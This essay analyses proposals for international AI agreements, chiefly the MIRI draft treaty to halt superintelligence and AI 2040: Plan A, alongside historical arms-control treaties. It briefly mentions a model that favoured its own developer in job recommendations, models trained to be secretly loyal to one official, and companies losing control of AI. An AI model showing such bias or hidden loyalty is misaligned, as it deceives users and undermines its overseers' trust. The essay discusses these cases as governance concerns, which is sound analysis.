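- **The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.** The Soviet Union gave up a larger force of missiles, partly because American missiles in Europe could reach Moscow while its own could not reach Washington. The sample includes this treaty because it also banned conventional missiles of the same range.
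- **The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe of 1990.** The Soviet-led Warsaw Pact destroyed far more tanks and other equipment than NATO, so that both had equal limits.
- **The Belfast Agreement of 1998.** Britain reduced its forces in Northern Ireland.

The stronger side seems more likely to give ground when it is short of resources. It did so in five of the nine cases where Lippert thought it was short, but in only two of the other 20. The full theory correctly predicts 23 of the 29 outcomes, only one more than guessing "no change" every time. Lippert also had to judge from speeches and histories whether a government felt poor or threatened, and another historian might judge some cases differently.

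The sample contains only signed agreements, so the finding partly reflects which drafts strong states would accept. That is still useful for predicting an AI agreement. American companies are spending more on AI than ever, so Lippert's theory implies that the United States has little reason to accept equality with China unless it comes to see the race as too dangerous.

Agreements on equal terms have not always lasted, either. Eric Edelman, writing for the think tank CSBA in 2021, describes how Russia came to resent the missile treaty because it bound only two countries while China and others built up their own missiles. Russia developed a missile that the treaty banned, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Russia also suspended its participation in the treaty on conventional forces. Two leading AI countries that agreed to equal terms would have a similar reason to worry about other countries,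 and might try to restrict them too.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington treaty reduced one inequality and preserved another. After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were planning huge battleships they could barely afford. In the treaty, they agreed with France and Italy to limit the total tonnage of their largest warships, scrap many of them and mostly stop building new ones for ten years.

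| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Lippert counts this as a change because Britain, the strongest party, gave up its lead over the United States. The treaty limited Japan to 60 per cent of either navy's strength. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* treats that ratio as imposed by Britain and the United States, and as an example of states using arms control to gain an advantage.

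Japan had asked for 70 per cent. Its naval planners thought an attacking fleet crossing the Pacific would need to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender's. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, and at 60 per cent, 1.67 times. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions and knew its delegates could settle for 60 per cent, so the American side held out for that.

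In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific. Maurer notes that the limits on battleships and bases together were meant to favour the defender. Japan's navy was smaller, but its rivals would have to fight it far from any well-defended port of their own.

The treaty may even have narrowed the gap. The United States had a much larger economy and could have outbuilt Japan in an open race, as it later did during the Second World War. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, accepted the ratio partly for this reason. Many Japanese officers still saw the ratio as a national humiliation. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. Within a year Japan had begun building the battleship *Yamato*, of about 64,000 tons, well over the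 treaty's limit of 35,000 tons for a single ship.

Long before that, the competition had moved to other ships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, so navies built many at the maximum size. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed much of this gap by limiting cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well.

An AI agreement could have the same loophole. If it capped the size of training runs but not their number, a country with more chips could train more models at the limit and still have more computing power left for research and for running its models. A freeze on total compute would close that loophole but might cause the other problem. On Epoch AI's estimates of where chips have gone, a freeze would leave China with about one-seventh of America's compute, a much worse ratio than the one Japan resented.

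### How the limits shape the ranking

Arms negotiators have long argued about what counts as an equal sacrifice. In talks on European forces before the 1990 treaty, Moscow wanted both sides to make equal cuts, while NATO wanted them to end with equal forces. Suppose one country has 90 units of compute and its rival has 30. If each gives up 15, the leader's advantage grows from 3:1 to 5:1. If each gives up half, the advantage stays at 3:1. A common ceiling of 30 or a complete ban would make them equal.

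The Washington treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both preserved a ranking among states. The first limited Japan to a fixed proportion of British and American capital-ship tonnage, and the second reserved nuclear-weapon status for countries that had tested a weapon before a date already past. The European treaties of 1987 and 1990 reduced this kind of inequality by setting common ceilings, and the Chemical Weapons Convention went furthest by setting the ceiling at zero for everyone. None of these treaties moved production into a single international project. Only the Baruch Plan would have done so on a large scale, and it never took effect.

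The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a limited form of centralisation. A country that makes Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes must make most of them at a single small plant, with exceptions for laboratories and a few other sites. The rule concentrates a dangerous activity where inspectors can watch it, but each country may have its own plant. An AI agreement could similarly confine risky training runs to one monitored data centre per country without merging rival projects.

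## A treaty to halt superintelligence: the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban everyone from developing more powerful AI, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons. Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published this draft in November 2025. They think superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction justifies a halt, for decades if necessary. They don't expect governments to sign soon, but they want to give leaders who come to share their fears a text to start from.

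### The limits on training

The rules depend on how much compute a developer uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, the draft's upper limit. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, was trained with about three times that limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. They therefore limit compute, and set the limit low to leave a margin for error and for better algorithms.

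Companies could keep running the models they already have, including the 50 to 100 that had passed the upper limit by mid-2025. The leading companies would therefore keep their lead, though they could not extend it. For example, an American company could go on selling access to its best existing model, but an Indian company could not train a competitor to it and would have to rent the American model or run an open-weight one.

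The agreement's technical body could also grant exemptions, even above the upper limit, for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety evaluations.

### Finding and watching the chips

The draft treaty would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Governments would not have to take ownership of the clusters. Large data centres could stay where they are, but smaller clusters might have to move to larger facilities, where their owners would use them remotely.

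Members would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. That looks optimistic, because finding the smallest ones would take two years, according to the draft's own appendix. Small clusters are harder to find because 50 H100s could fit in an ordinary office, while satellites can detect the building, power lines and heat of a data centre with 10,000.

Inspectors would then check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. They could use cameras, measure electricity use and repeat a sample of the operator's declared work. They could also slow the connections between groups of chips, because large training runs need chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Military and intelligence sites could get less intrusive checks, which would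 make the agreement easier to sign but might give a government somewhere to hide a project.

Monitoring would start at the chip factory. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but both the United States and China would have to approve any sale of chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues are stricter about the machines because chips last only a few years, whereas a factory could keep supplying a country long after that country left the agreement. This rule would concentrate power more than most of the draft's provisions, because any member that wanted to build a chip industry with imported equipment would need permission from two governments. Those two governments could also cap how many AI chips the world makes each year.

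### Restrictions on research

Scher and colleagues assume that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, work that takes 16 H100s today would take less than one after three years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. They would rather restrict research into better algorithms. They also worry about sudden advances such as the transformer, which alone saved about as much compute as two average years of progress.

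The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways to spread training across many sites or otherwise evade the limits;
- better methods of making AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

The technical body would ban some of this work and let the rest continue under monitoring. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted.

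The treaty would change little about what many university researchers may study, but those who work on machine learning would be less sure what is allowed. Suppose a doctoral student finds a way to train a model to read medical scans using a tenth of the usual compute. The application is permitted, but the method might work just as well for a general-purpose model, so the technical body would have to decide whether she could publish it.

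Universities would also have less freedom to experiment. Any cluster larger than 16 H100s would come under inspection, and according to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, that is about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. A laboratory in São Paulo that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would have to submit all its code and data, then wait for American and Chinese inspectors to come and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. Brazil would have a representative in the division that defines restricted research, but no equivalent say over the run.

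Open-weight developers would lose more. Nobody can recall weights already downloaded, so the draft leaves existing open models in use and limits only how much anyone may retrain them. Developers could still publish the weights of new models trained within the limits, but training could use at most about a third of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, and above 10²² FLOP it could use only methods on an approved list. Open models usually lag behind the best closed ones, and that gap would last as long as the halt did.

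The approved list reduces Carlsmith's problem with secrets but does not remove it. Inspectors would see a developer's code, but the code should contain only methods that the technical body had already approved. A developer with an unpublished method would have to disclose it to the body or not use it. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information and the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

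Checking compliance with the research ban may be the hardest part of the plan. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Members would also have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. These measures might expose a large secret project, but a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers could escape notice. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) called this part of the plan one of its weak points.

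### A council of two

The draft treaty would not merge laboratories, so it would not centralise development in the usual sense. It would, however, concentrate decision power in an Executive Council, which would begin with only the United States and China and would control the technical body. The two countries would have to agree on the budget, the choice of director and general policy, and either could veto the technical body's proposals. They would receive everything the body learned, while other members would receive what the body or the council chose to share.

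The council could amend the agreement without a vote of the other members. Those members could suggest changes, which the council could ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. Under the draft's terms, the United States and China could agree to allow themselves larger training runs and keep the old limit for everyone else. They would have to present this as serving the agreement's purpose, but they would also decide whether it did.

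Scher and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the council small. No agreement can work without the two leading AI countries, which will have great influence whatever its terms. A smaller council can also change the rules faster, for example if a new algorithm suddenly makes the training limit too high. Scher and colleagues leave the council's membership to the negotiators, and the council could admit other countries, but MIRI thinks it may never have more than the first two members.

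The first reason is hard to dispute, though influence is not the same as sole control. The second is weaker, because the draft already has a faster procedure for emergencies. The technical body's director could change a limit immediately, and the change would expire after 30 days unless the council extended it. A council of 15 could also vote on an extension in that time.

The rule that both council members must agree also weakens inspections. Any treaty member could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but the council would have to approve it, and no rule stops a council member from voting on its own case. If American intelligence found a hidden data centre in China, Beijing could block the inspection. The MIRI draft therefore gives the strongest protection from inspectors to the two countries most able to build superintelligence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an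 accused country cannot veto an inspection.

Washington and Beijing could each still investigate the other with their own spies and satellites, and the draft relies heavily on their doing so. The version that Scher presented in August 2025 relied instead on a central international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. By November, the draft had shifted much of the verification to the two governments. The two rivals therefore need less trust in an international agency, but every other member depends more on what they find and report.

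### Countries that stay outside

A halt would fail if a country outside the treaty built superintelligence, so the draft puts heavy pressure on non-members. They would normally be unable to buy AI chips or chipmaking machines, and their existing chips would gradually wear out. MIRI also proposes banning imports of their AI services, imposing economic sanctions and sabotaging prohibited projects. Researchers who moved abroad to do banned work would risk arrest.

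Members would get access to shared computing clusters, and poorer ones would get technical help. MIRI expects the cost of monitoring to discourage small countries in particular, and wants the major economies to pay for much of the early work. A country with no chip industry might well be better off joining, but it would have to accept foreign inspectors to avoid a shortage of chips.

The draft would let any member use cyberattacks or military force, as a last resort, to stop a project aimed at superintelligence, whether or not the host country had signed. It presumes that any unauthorised training run above the limits has that aim. A non-member that trained a model equivalent to DeepSeek-V3 could therefore be attacked, even though the model would be no more dangerous than the one people already use.

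The draft treaty would require the attacker to have credible evidence, use no more force than necessary and explain publicly what would make it stop. The attacker could not annex territory or try to change the government. The council would review the attack, and members would promise not to retaliate if it met the conditions. Scher and colleagues argue that explicit rules are better than none because states would attack a project they found threatening anyway, as Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites.

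The rules may restrain members, but they cannot make an attack lawful in the eyes of a country that never accepted them. The draft cites the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but that right covers responses to an armed attack, and a training run is not obviously one. Nor would the attacked country have promised not to retaliate. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could also veto a finding against itself. In practice, this power would threaten weak countries much more than strong ones, because a strike on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war.

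Leaving the treaty would also be difficult. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, destroy or hand over its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Afterwards, the others could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms make sense if one defector could kill everyone, but they also mean that a country with good reason to distrust the council could leave only by giving up much of its computing industry.

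### Surveillance and the alternative

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. A halt would give governments time to prevent that. They add that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities, restricts some research and carries out extensive surveillance.

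The argument for the treaty is that a halt may prevent extinction if superintelligence cannot be controlled, and prevents a tiny group from owning it if it can. Someone who expects neither outcome, and thinks AI will improve gradually with several companies competing, has much less reason to accept rule by two governments.

Existing surveillance is also a poor guide to what is safe to add. An authoritarian member could use the treaty as an excuse to question scientists it already disliked, and other countries would find it awkward to object to a measure they had endorsed. The MIRI draft suggests narrow powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. It lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews, but this will not help a researcher whom that state is abusing. It also requires inspectors to protect private information, but it provides no independent body to hear a researcher's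 complaint.

The one real check on the council is that its two members are rivals and neither can change the rules alone. This should stop either from using the agreement against the other. It protects other countries much less, because the two members may share an interest in keeping them behind. The superpowers cooperated on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for that reason.

### The 2023 compute-cap treaty

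A halt does not have to put two governments in charge. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the same upper limit in a much shorter text that gives no country a special role.

| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|
| New models above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |
| Existing models above 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed, with limits on retraining | Banned, including possession and use |
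| Smaller models | American and Chinese inspectors approve runs from 10²² FLOP | Each government regulates its own developers from 10²¹ FLOP |
| Changes to the limits | Technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | A future agency, with yearly reviews by all members |
| Leaving | 12 months' notice and loss of large AI clusters | Six months' notice |

Miotti's treaty would ban GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and every model since then that was trained with more compute. The countries leading in AI would have to give up their best existing models, so the treaty would treat countries more equally, but it would also be much harder to get signed.

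The treaty appears to concentrate power less partly because it leaves members to negotiate the difficult questions later, including how the agency votes and who runs it. The agency would also study very powerful AI systems, and Miotti leaves open whether it could train them. If it could, it might become the only legal developer of frontier AI in the world.

### How a temporary halt becomes permanent

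Scher and colleagues want the halt to end once people can build superintelligence safely, but their agreement has no end date. Suppose most experts think the danger has passed after 20 years. The United States wants to raise the limit, but China fears that American companies would pull ahead again. China's veto would keep the limit in place for the whole world, including countries that never had a vote. Companies that earn money from the old models might also lobby to keep the limit.

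The MIRI draft suggests some conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers might first need a record of solving safety problems over several years and broad agreement that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments might need strong controls on misuse and a jointly monitored AI project. But these conditions appear in the draft's explanation, not in its fifteen articles, so the council could lift the restrictions before the conditions were met or keep the restrictions afterwards.

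The halt might also prolong itself by delaying the safety research needed to end it. Some of that research requires experiments on more capable models, which is why Carlsmith prefers a slowdown with approved steps. The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations, but only if the technical body grants them and neither council member objects.

Other treaties offer little guidance on when to end a halt. Finke's survey of eight agreements found no criteria for ending any of them entirely, though some had end dates. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, for example, had a 15-year term that could be extended. A date is easy to check, but it may arrive before the danger has passed or long after.

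Finke compares several conditions that could trigger a higher compute limit. He cares most about whether a condition tracks the real danger, then about how much freedom it leaves governments.

- **No serious AI accidents for some time.** This is easy to observe, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident. A good record with weak models also says little about stronger ones.
- **Approval by a council of experts.** Experts can weigh many kinds of evidence, but they may be more or less cautious than the governments they advise.
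- **Progress in safety and preparedness.** This comes closest to the purpose of the halt, but researchers do not agree on how to measure it.
- **A joint AI project.** Any country whose participation was essential could keep the limits in place by refusing to join.

He concludes that nobody can write good conditions yet. The new organisation he recommends would have five years to propose some, which would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might be too short.

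The organisation would write the conditions, but governments would make the final decision. Finke's imagined pact between China and the NATO states would have 33 parties. If each independently had a 95 per cent chance of accepting the conditions, there would be an 18 per cent chance that all 33 accepted, compared with 90 per cent for two parties. NATO allies would not vote independently, so the true difference would be smaller. The calculation still shows why he mentions letting a smaller group decide for everyone, which would bring back the problem of the two-member council.

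The two plans also differ on how much notice a country must give before withdrawing. Finke recommends four months, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre, so that a member can leave in time to respond if an outsider is about to catch up. The MIRI draft requires 12 months, which gives the other members time to remove the departing country's chips.

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the parties renew it. If renewal must be unanimous, any one country can end the limits by vetoing renewal, whereas a veto in an agreement with no end date can keep them in place. That favours whichever country is most ready to race to build superintelligence, and developers who expect the limits to expire can spend the last years preparing. A sunset clause would therefore prevent a permanent freeze, but it would also give the leading AI powers more influence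 over when the freeze ends.

The limits could outlast the council. The special powers of the United States and China could end after, say, five years, and a larger council in which neither had a veto could then decide when to lift the halt. The two countries might refuse to sign on those terms, but if they did sign, other countries would at least know how long they were agreeing to be governed by them.

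## AI 2040: Plan A, with separate projects and open research

Like the MIRI draft, *AI 2040: Plan A* starts from a deal between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published the plan in July 2026. The MIRI draft would stop frontier development and let the two governments decide when it restarts, but under Plan A development would continue in separate companies, each under its own government. Rivals would check on one another by reading one another's research.

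The plan is written as a year-by-year story that runs to 2040. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans turn out to be unworkable once somebody details how to carry them out, and that writing a scenario is a way to check whether a plan would work.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text but is not a named author, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that American leaders in the story make only good decisions, while other countries have to behave believably. The story can therefore show that the parts of the plan fit together, but its happy ending is not evidence that a real president would choose the plan. The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at between 5 and 20 per cent. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a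 plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo thinks the risk of total catastrophe would be about 15 per cent even if that happened.

In the story, the president proposes the deal in the late 2020s, when companies are close to automating AI research. The deal bans intelligence explosions, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. Companies may still train better models, up to a ceiling that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause development, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems for safety research. They build superintelligence around 2040, but could have extended the pause if the safety problems had remained unsolved.

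### Declared data centres and tracked chips

Each country would first declare where its AI chips are and let the other inspect the sites. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 per cent of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres, so inspectors could ignore laptops and small companies' servers.

80,000 Hours estimates that the monitoring hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, or perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre. For a $10 billion site, that would be $10 million to $100 million. Nobody has finished developing this equipment. Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations working on it, thinks development would take one to two years.

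New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can design or make them. The two governments would tell those companies to supply only licensed customers, and would send auditors to the factories. Inspectors would trace existing chips through sales records, and Alexander reports an estimate that they could find 98.5 per cent of them. Those chips would then go to licensed data centres that the other side could audit.

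That may be optimistic. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of the compute in China, which would be roughly 3 per cent of the world's. Even if inspectors found all the chips that weren't smuggled, they would have to find more than half of the smuggled ones to reach 98.5 per cent. Kokotajlo worries that Beijing may not know where the smuggled chips are, in which case it could not prove it was complying. He would like Washington to either enforce its export controls properly or drop them.

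### Publishing the research

AI 2040: Plan A proposes an arrangement called total research transparency. Data centres that train models would publish logs of their activity, including each model's design, how the company trained it and what the company did to make it safe. Data centres that serve customers would keep their users' conversations private. Companies would keep finished models' weights secret, because anyone who had them could remove a model's refusal to help with, say, a biological weapon.

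Plan A solves the problem Carlsmith raises, that an assessor might leak a developer's secrets, by leaving developers with very few secrets. An American developer's new training method would appear on a public website when the developer used it. Chinese experts could then judge the safety case on the full evidence, and Chinese companies could copy the method.

Openness also lets countries do without a common regulator. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the co-authors, points out that if research stayed secret, only a central body with privileged access could write detailed safety rules. Regulators without that access would have to rely on crude rules, such as compute caps. If everyone can see the research, national regulators can compare their rules and negotiate until they match. An American company would answer to an American regulator, whereas under the MIRI draft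 it would need Chinese approval for its larger training runs.

Public logs should also expose violations sooner, because competitors could look for faults at any time. An auditor who visits once a month gives a company weeks to do something dangerous, and may not recognise it if the company calls it safety research. Kokotajlo compares scrutiny by competitors to a court in which both sides have lawyers. However, competitors would also have reason to exaggerate the faults they found, and a regulator would still have to decide who was right. Kokotajlo's greatest worry about the plan is that regulators will approve something dangerous.

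*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* compares total transparency with two versions that are more secretive. Its figures are rough personal estimates based on the assumption that half of AI progress comes from more training compute and half from better algorithms and data.

| Version | What outsiders learn | Safety-relevant information that reaches the wider world | Progress a covert project could use |
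|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost all training code and algorithms | 90% | 38% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports from isolated auditors | 40% | 24% |
| Algorithmic security | An occasional yes-or-no signal | 0% | 7% |

On these numbers, moving from filtered to total transparency more than doubles what the world learns about safety, but it also increases what a covert project has to work with by more than half. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends mostly on how dangerous covert projects are.

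### Switches and data centres abroad

Companies would keep building data centres under the deal, so if it collapsed they could race with far more compute than they had at the start. In Kokotajlo's example, companies that are a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033. Plan A would therefore let each country destroy the compute that the other had added since the deal began.

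One option is a shutdown switch. New American chips would need a regular code from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Either government could disable the other's new chips without hurting anyone by withholding the code. But a government might worry that its rival had found a way to run chips without the code.

The other way is for each country to build its new data centres near its rival, with the United States building in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, Chinese troops could easily seize the Mongolian sites, and the Americans would wreck the chips before they left. This would be much less likely to start a world war than Chinese missiles fired at data centres outside Washington. Kokotajlo recommends using both methods, though either might be enough.

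The sites have to be close to the rival because, according to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, the owner of a distant site might try to defend it, or the rival might decide that attacking it was not worth the trouble. Each country would also keep an agreed reserve of chips that nobody would destroy, so that both could return to something like the balance before the deal.

When his interviewer doubted that Canadians would accept this, Kokotajlo said that the parties could choose another country. Hosts might receive money, part ownership of the data centres and the ability to see what happened inside them. Hosting could give Mongolia, which has almost no AI industry, more influence over AI, but Mongolia would have to agree in advance that Chinese troops would go there first if the deal failed.

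### Who gains from open methods

The leading American developers would lose the most, because their methods are among their most valuable property. The United States would lose its lead in algorithms, which Kokotajlo calls a serious concession to China. It would keep its lead in compute, which the deal in the story partly locks in.

If the leading companies published their research, smaller companies would no longer have to rediscover it. Suppose a newcomer has a tenth of the leader's compute and lacks a method that cuts compute needs to a third. It can do only a thirtieth as much as the leader with its compute, but a tenth as much once the leader publishes the method. To catch up, the newcomer would still have to find the money for the other nine-tenths, because publishing research would not redistribute the compute that a few American companies already own.

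*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* expects the AI industry to resemble carmaking or telecoms, with many providers in many countries. Those industries are far from monopolies, but they are not easy to enter, and newcomers to AI would also need a licence to buy chips. In the story, governments later use tradable permits to limit the growth of compute and robots to about one doubling a year. Kokotajlo does not count this among the plan's core principles, but it could greatly affect small companies. If governments gave most of the permits to existing developers, newcomers would have to buy them from their competitors.

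The public would be able to check what companies put into their models. Kokotajlo mentions an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude was more likely to recommend a job when the employer was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. With full training records, outside researchers could look for signs that Anthropic had introduced this bias on purpose. They could also look for signs that a model had been trained to be secretly loyal to someone, for example to obey one official in a constitutional crisis.

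If competitors can copy every discovery, companies have less reason to pay for new ones. The authors welcome this for research that makes AI more capable, but it also weakens the incentive to fund safety research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests large subsidies, or patents that would temporarily let the inventor of a safety technique deploy more capable models. The patents would bring back some of the lead that transparency was supposed to remove.

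### Less concentrated than what?

Kokotajlo claims that Plan A would leave power less concentrated than the other plans his team considered. He does not claim that power would be less concentrated than it is today. He expects that a race would leave one to three companies in control of superintelligence. Compared with that, a dozen companies in several countries would be a great improvement. Someone who expects today's competition to continue without an intelligence explosion would see a smaller benefit.

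He accepts that even with many developers, a dozen chief executives and three presidents could form an oligarchy. Transparency would help outsiders see what they were doing, but he does not think it would be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. He suggests that the Supreme Court or a congressional committee could oversee the president's decisions about AI.

In the story, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and the government pays everyone a dividend from the sale of compute permits. People would not have to rely on an AI company for this income, but most would rely on the government. Kokotajlo himself warns that governments have less reason to care about citizens whose work they no longer need.

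### The leader's sacrifice

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A avoids the hardest bargaining by giving China access to algorithms and time to catch up. That concession makes the plan attractive to China but may make it unacceptable to the US government. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, China would see it as containment.

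Kokotajlo replies that the two governments could adjust the terms. If the United States thought it was giving away too much, it could ask for a larger compute advantage or something else in return. He also thinks Americans have selfish reasons to sign, because without a deal companies might lose control of their AI, the winner of a domestic power struggle might become a dictator, or frightened nuclear powers might start a war.

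He still thinks the United States is probably the less likely of the two to want a deal, because the country in the lead is tempted to believe things are going well. Lippert's study of European arms agreements is consistent with this, since the stronger side rarely made concessions unless it was short of resources. China may not want a deal yet either. Kokotajlo thinks its leaders probably expect to prevail in the long run, and would want a deal only if they lost that confidence or became more afraid of losing control of AI.

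The companies would also have to disclose their methods. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, argues that the public has an interest in knowing how developers train systems that work with more and more discretion. Full transparency would make it much harder for a company to hide secret loyalties in AI that governments and armed forces rely on. But governments would have to make some of the world's most powerful companies give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China.

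The post's writer expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. The writer works on such a system at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and so has both relevant knowledge and a stake in the question. Kokotajlo would be very happy with several independent auditors who could check the companies' answers against the underlying records. He prefers publication because companies or governments might corrupt the auditors, or the auditors might miss something that outsiders would have caught. Auditing between rival states would also bring back the risk that an auditor is a spy.

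He has since become more sympathetic to starting without China. The United States could regulate its own companies first, then seek a deal if China raced ahead. One rule might require frontier developers to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 20 per cent for research and training. He thinks the current split is perhaps half and half, and guesses that the rule would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. He thinks China would catch up only a little, because so much of its progress comes from copying American work. This first step would give neither government power over the other's developers.

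### What a covert project would receive

"AI 2040: Plan A" assumes that a covert project could use everything the open projects published. To limit the damage, the plan has the open projects slow their search for better algorithms and get more of their progress from compute, which guards can protect. Suppose the open projects become 100 times more effective over several years, ten times from algorithms and ten times from compute. A covert project could copy the algorithms from a website, but it would have to smuggle in ten times as many chips to match the gain from compute.

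The team imagined a Chinese project under a hydroelectric power station, supplied with smuggled chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute. Its own estimate is a risk of about 20 per cent that a covert project would overtake the open ones or get far enough to force them to act.

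Alexander reports a calculation that even a project with 1.5 per cent of the compute would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. At Carlsmith's rate of algorithmic progress, a project that size would take about four years to catch up with a leader that had stopped advancing. The longer estimate therefore depends partly on regulators slowing algorithmic research, including research whose results would be public.

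Kokotajlo replies more generally that anyone who thinks a tiny project could reach superintelligence in two years should also think that today's largest companies could do it in months, which makes the present race even more dangerous. This is a good argument for addressing the race, but it does not show that Plan A would contain the covert project.

A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog thought China would gain by signing and cheating, because the deal would slow the United States even if China's secret project failed. That underestimates what China could lose if the United States found out and disabled China's new data centres. But slowing the United States could still give China a reason to sign that has little to do with safety.

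Others would rather keep the research secret. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, one commenter feared that somebody would publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted to confine advanced research to people with security clearances and to station Chinese officials permanently in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would then have the dangerous algorithm and could each run it in secret. Shared secrecy would keep the algorithm from small groups but leave it with the two states best able to use it. One of the plan's authors added that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

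### Two governments above the rest

Under Plan A, other countries with large AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain would join a body called the Consortium within a year or two. Alexander calls these countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules in return for access to AI, data centres and a share of the wealth. Kokotajlo admits that the team was vague about how much power each country would have.

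The United States and China would jointly decide how capable anyone's AI could be and which customers chip factories could supply. A French company could therefore read every published training method and still be unable to build a frontier model. The two countries could use these powers to keep everyone else behind, much as they could under the MIRI draft. Transparency would expose such a policy, but the excluded countries would have few ways to resist it.

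No one would judge disputes between the United States and China either. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements short of destroying compute. In the story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns continually on the job, which could be very profitable but could also defeat existing safety methods. Kokotajlo says that if the Chinese regulator allowed the work, Washington could threaten tariffs or, in an extreme case, destroy China's new data centres. Neither country would have a formal veto over the other, but both would have far more influence over the outcome than a country that could not credibly threaten tariffs or the destruction of data centres.

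In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander says that critics of the monitoring often called the plan Orwellian, and suggests that Silicon Valley is too quick to see world dictatorship in ordinary regulation. Plan A would monitor large data centres but not personal computers. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* also rules out surveilling researchers to stop leaks, which sets the plan apart from the MIRI draft. Under total transparency, researchers' work is already public, so there is much less reason to watch them.

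### The switch as a threat

A government that can turn off its rival's data centres might use that power in a trade dispute. Kokotajlo wants to prevent this by ensuring that using it would badly hurt the government's own country. If the United States disabled China's new chips, China would presumably disable America's, so neither should do it except to stop something worse.

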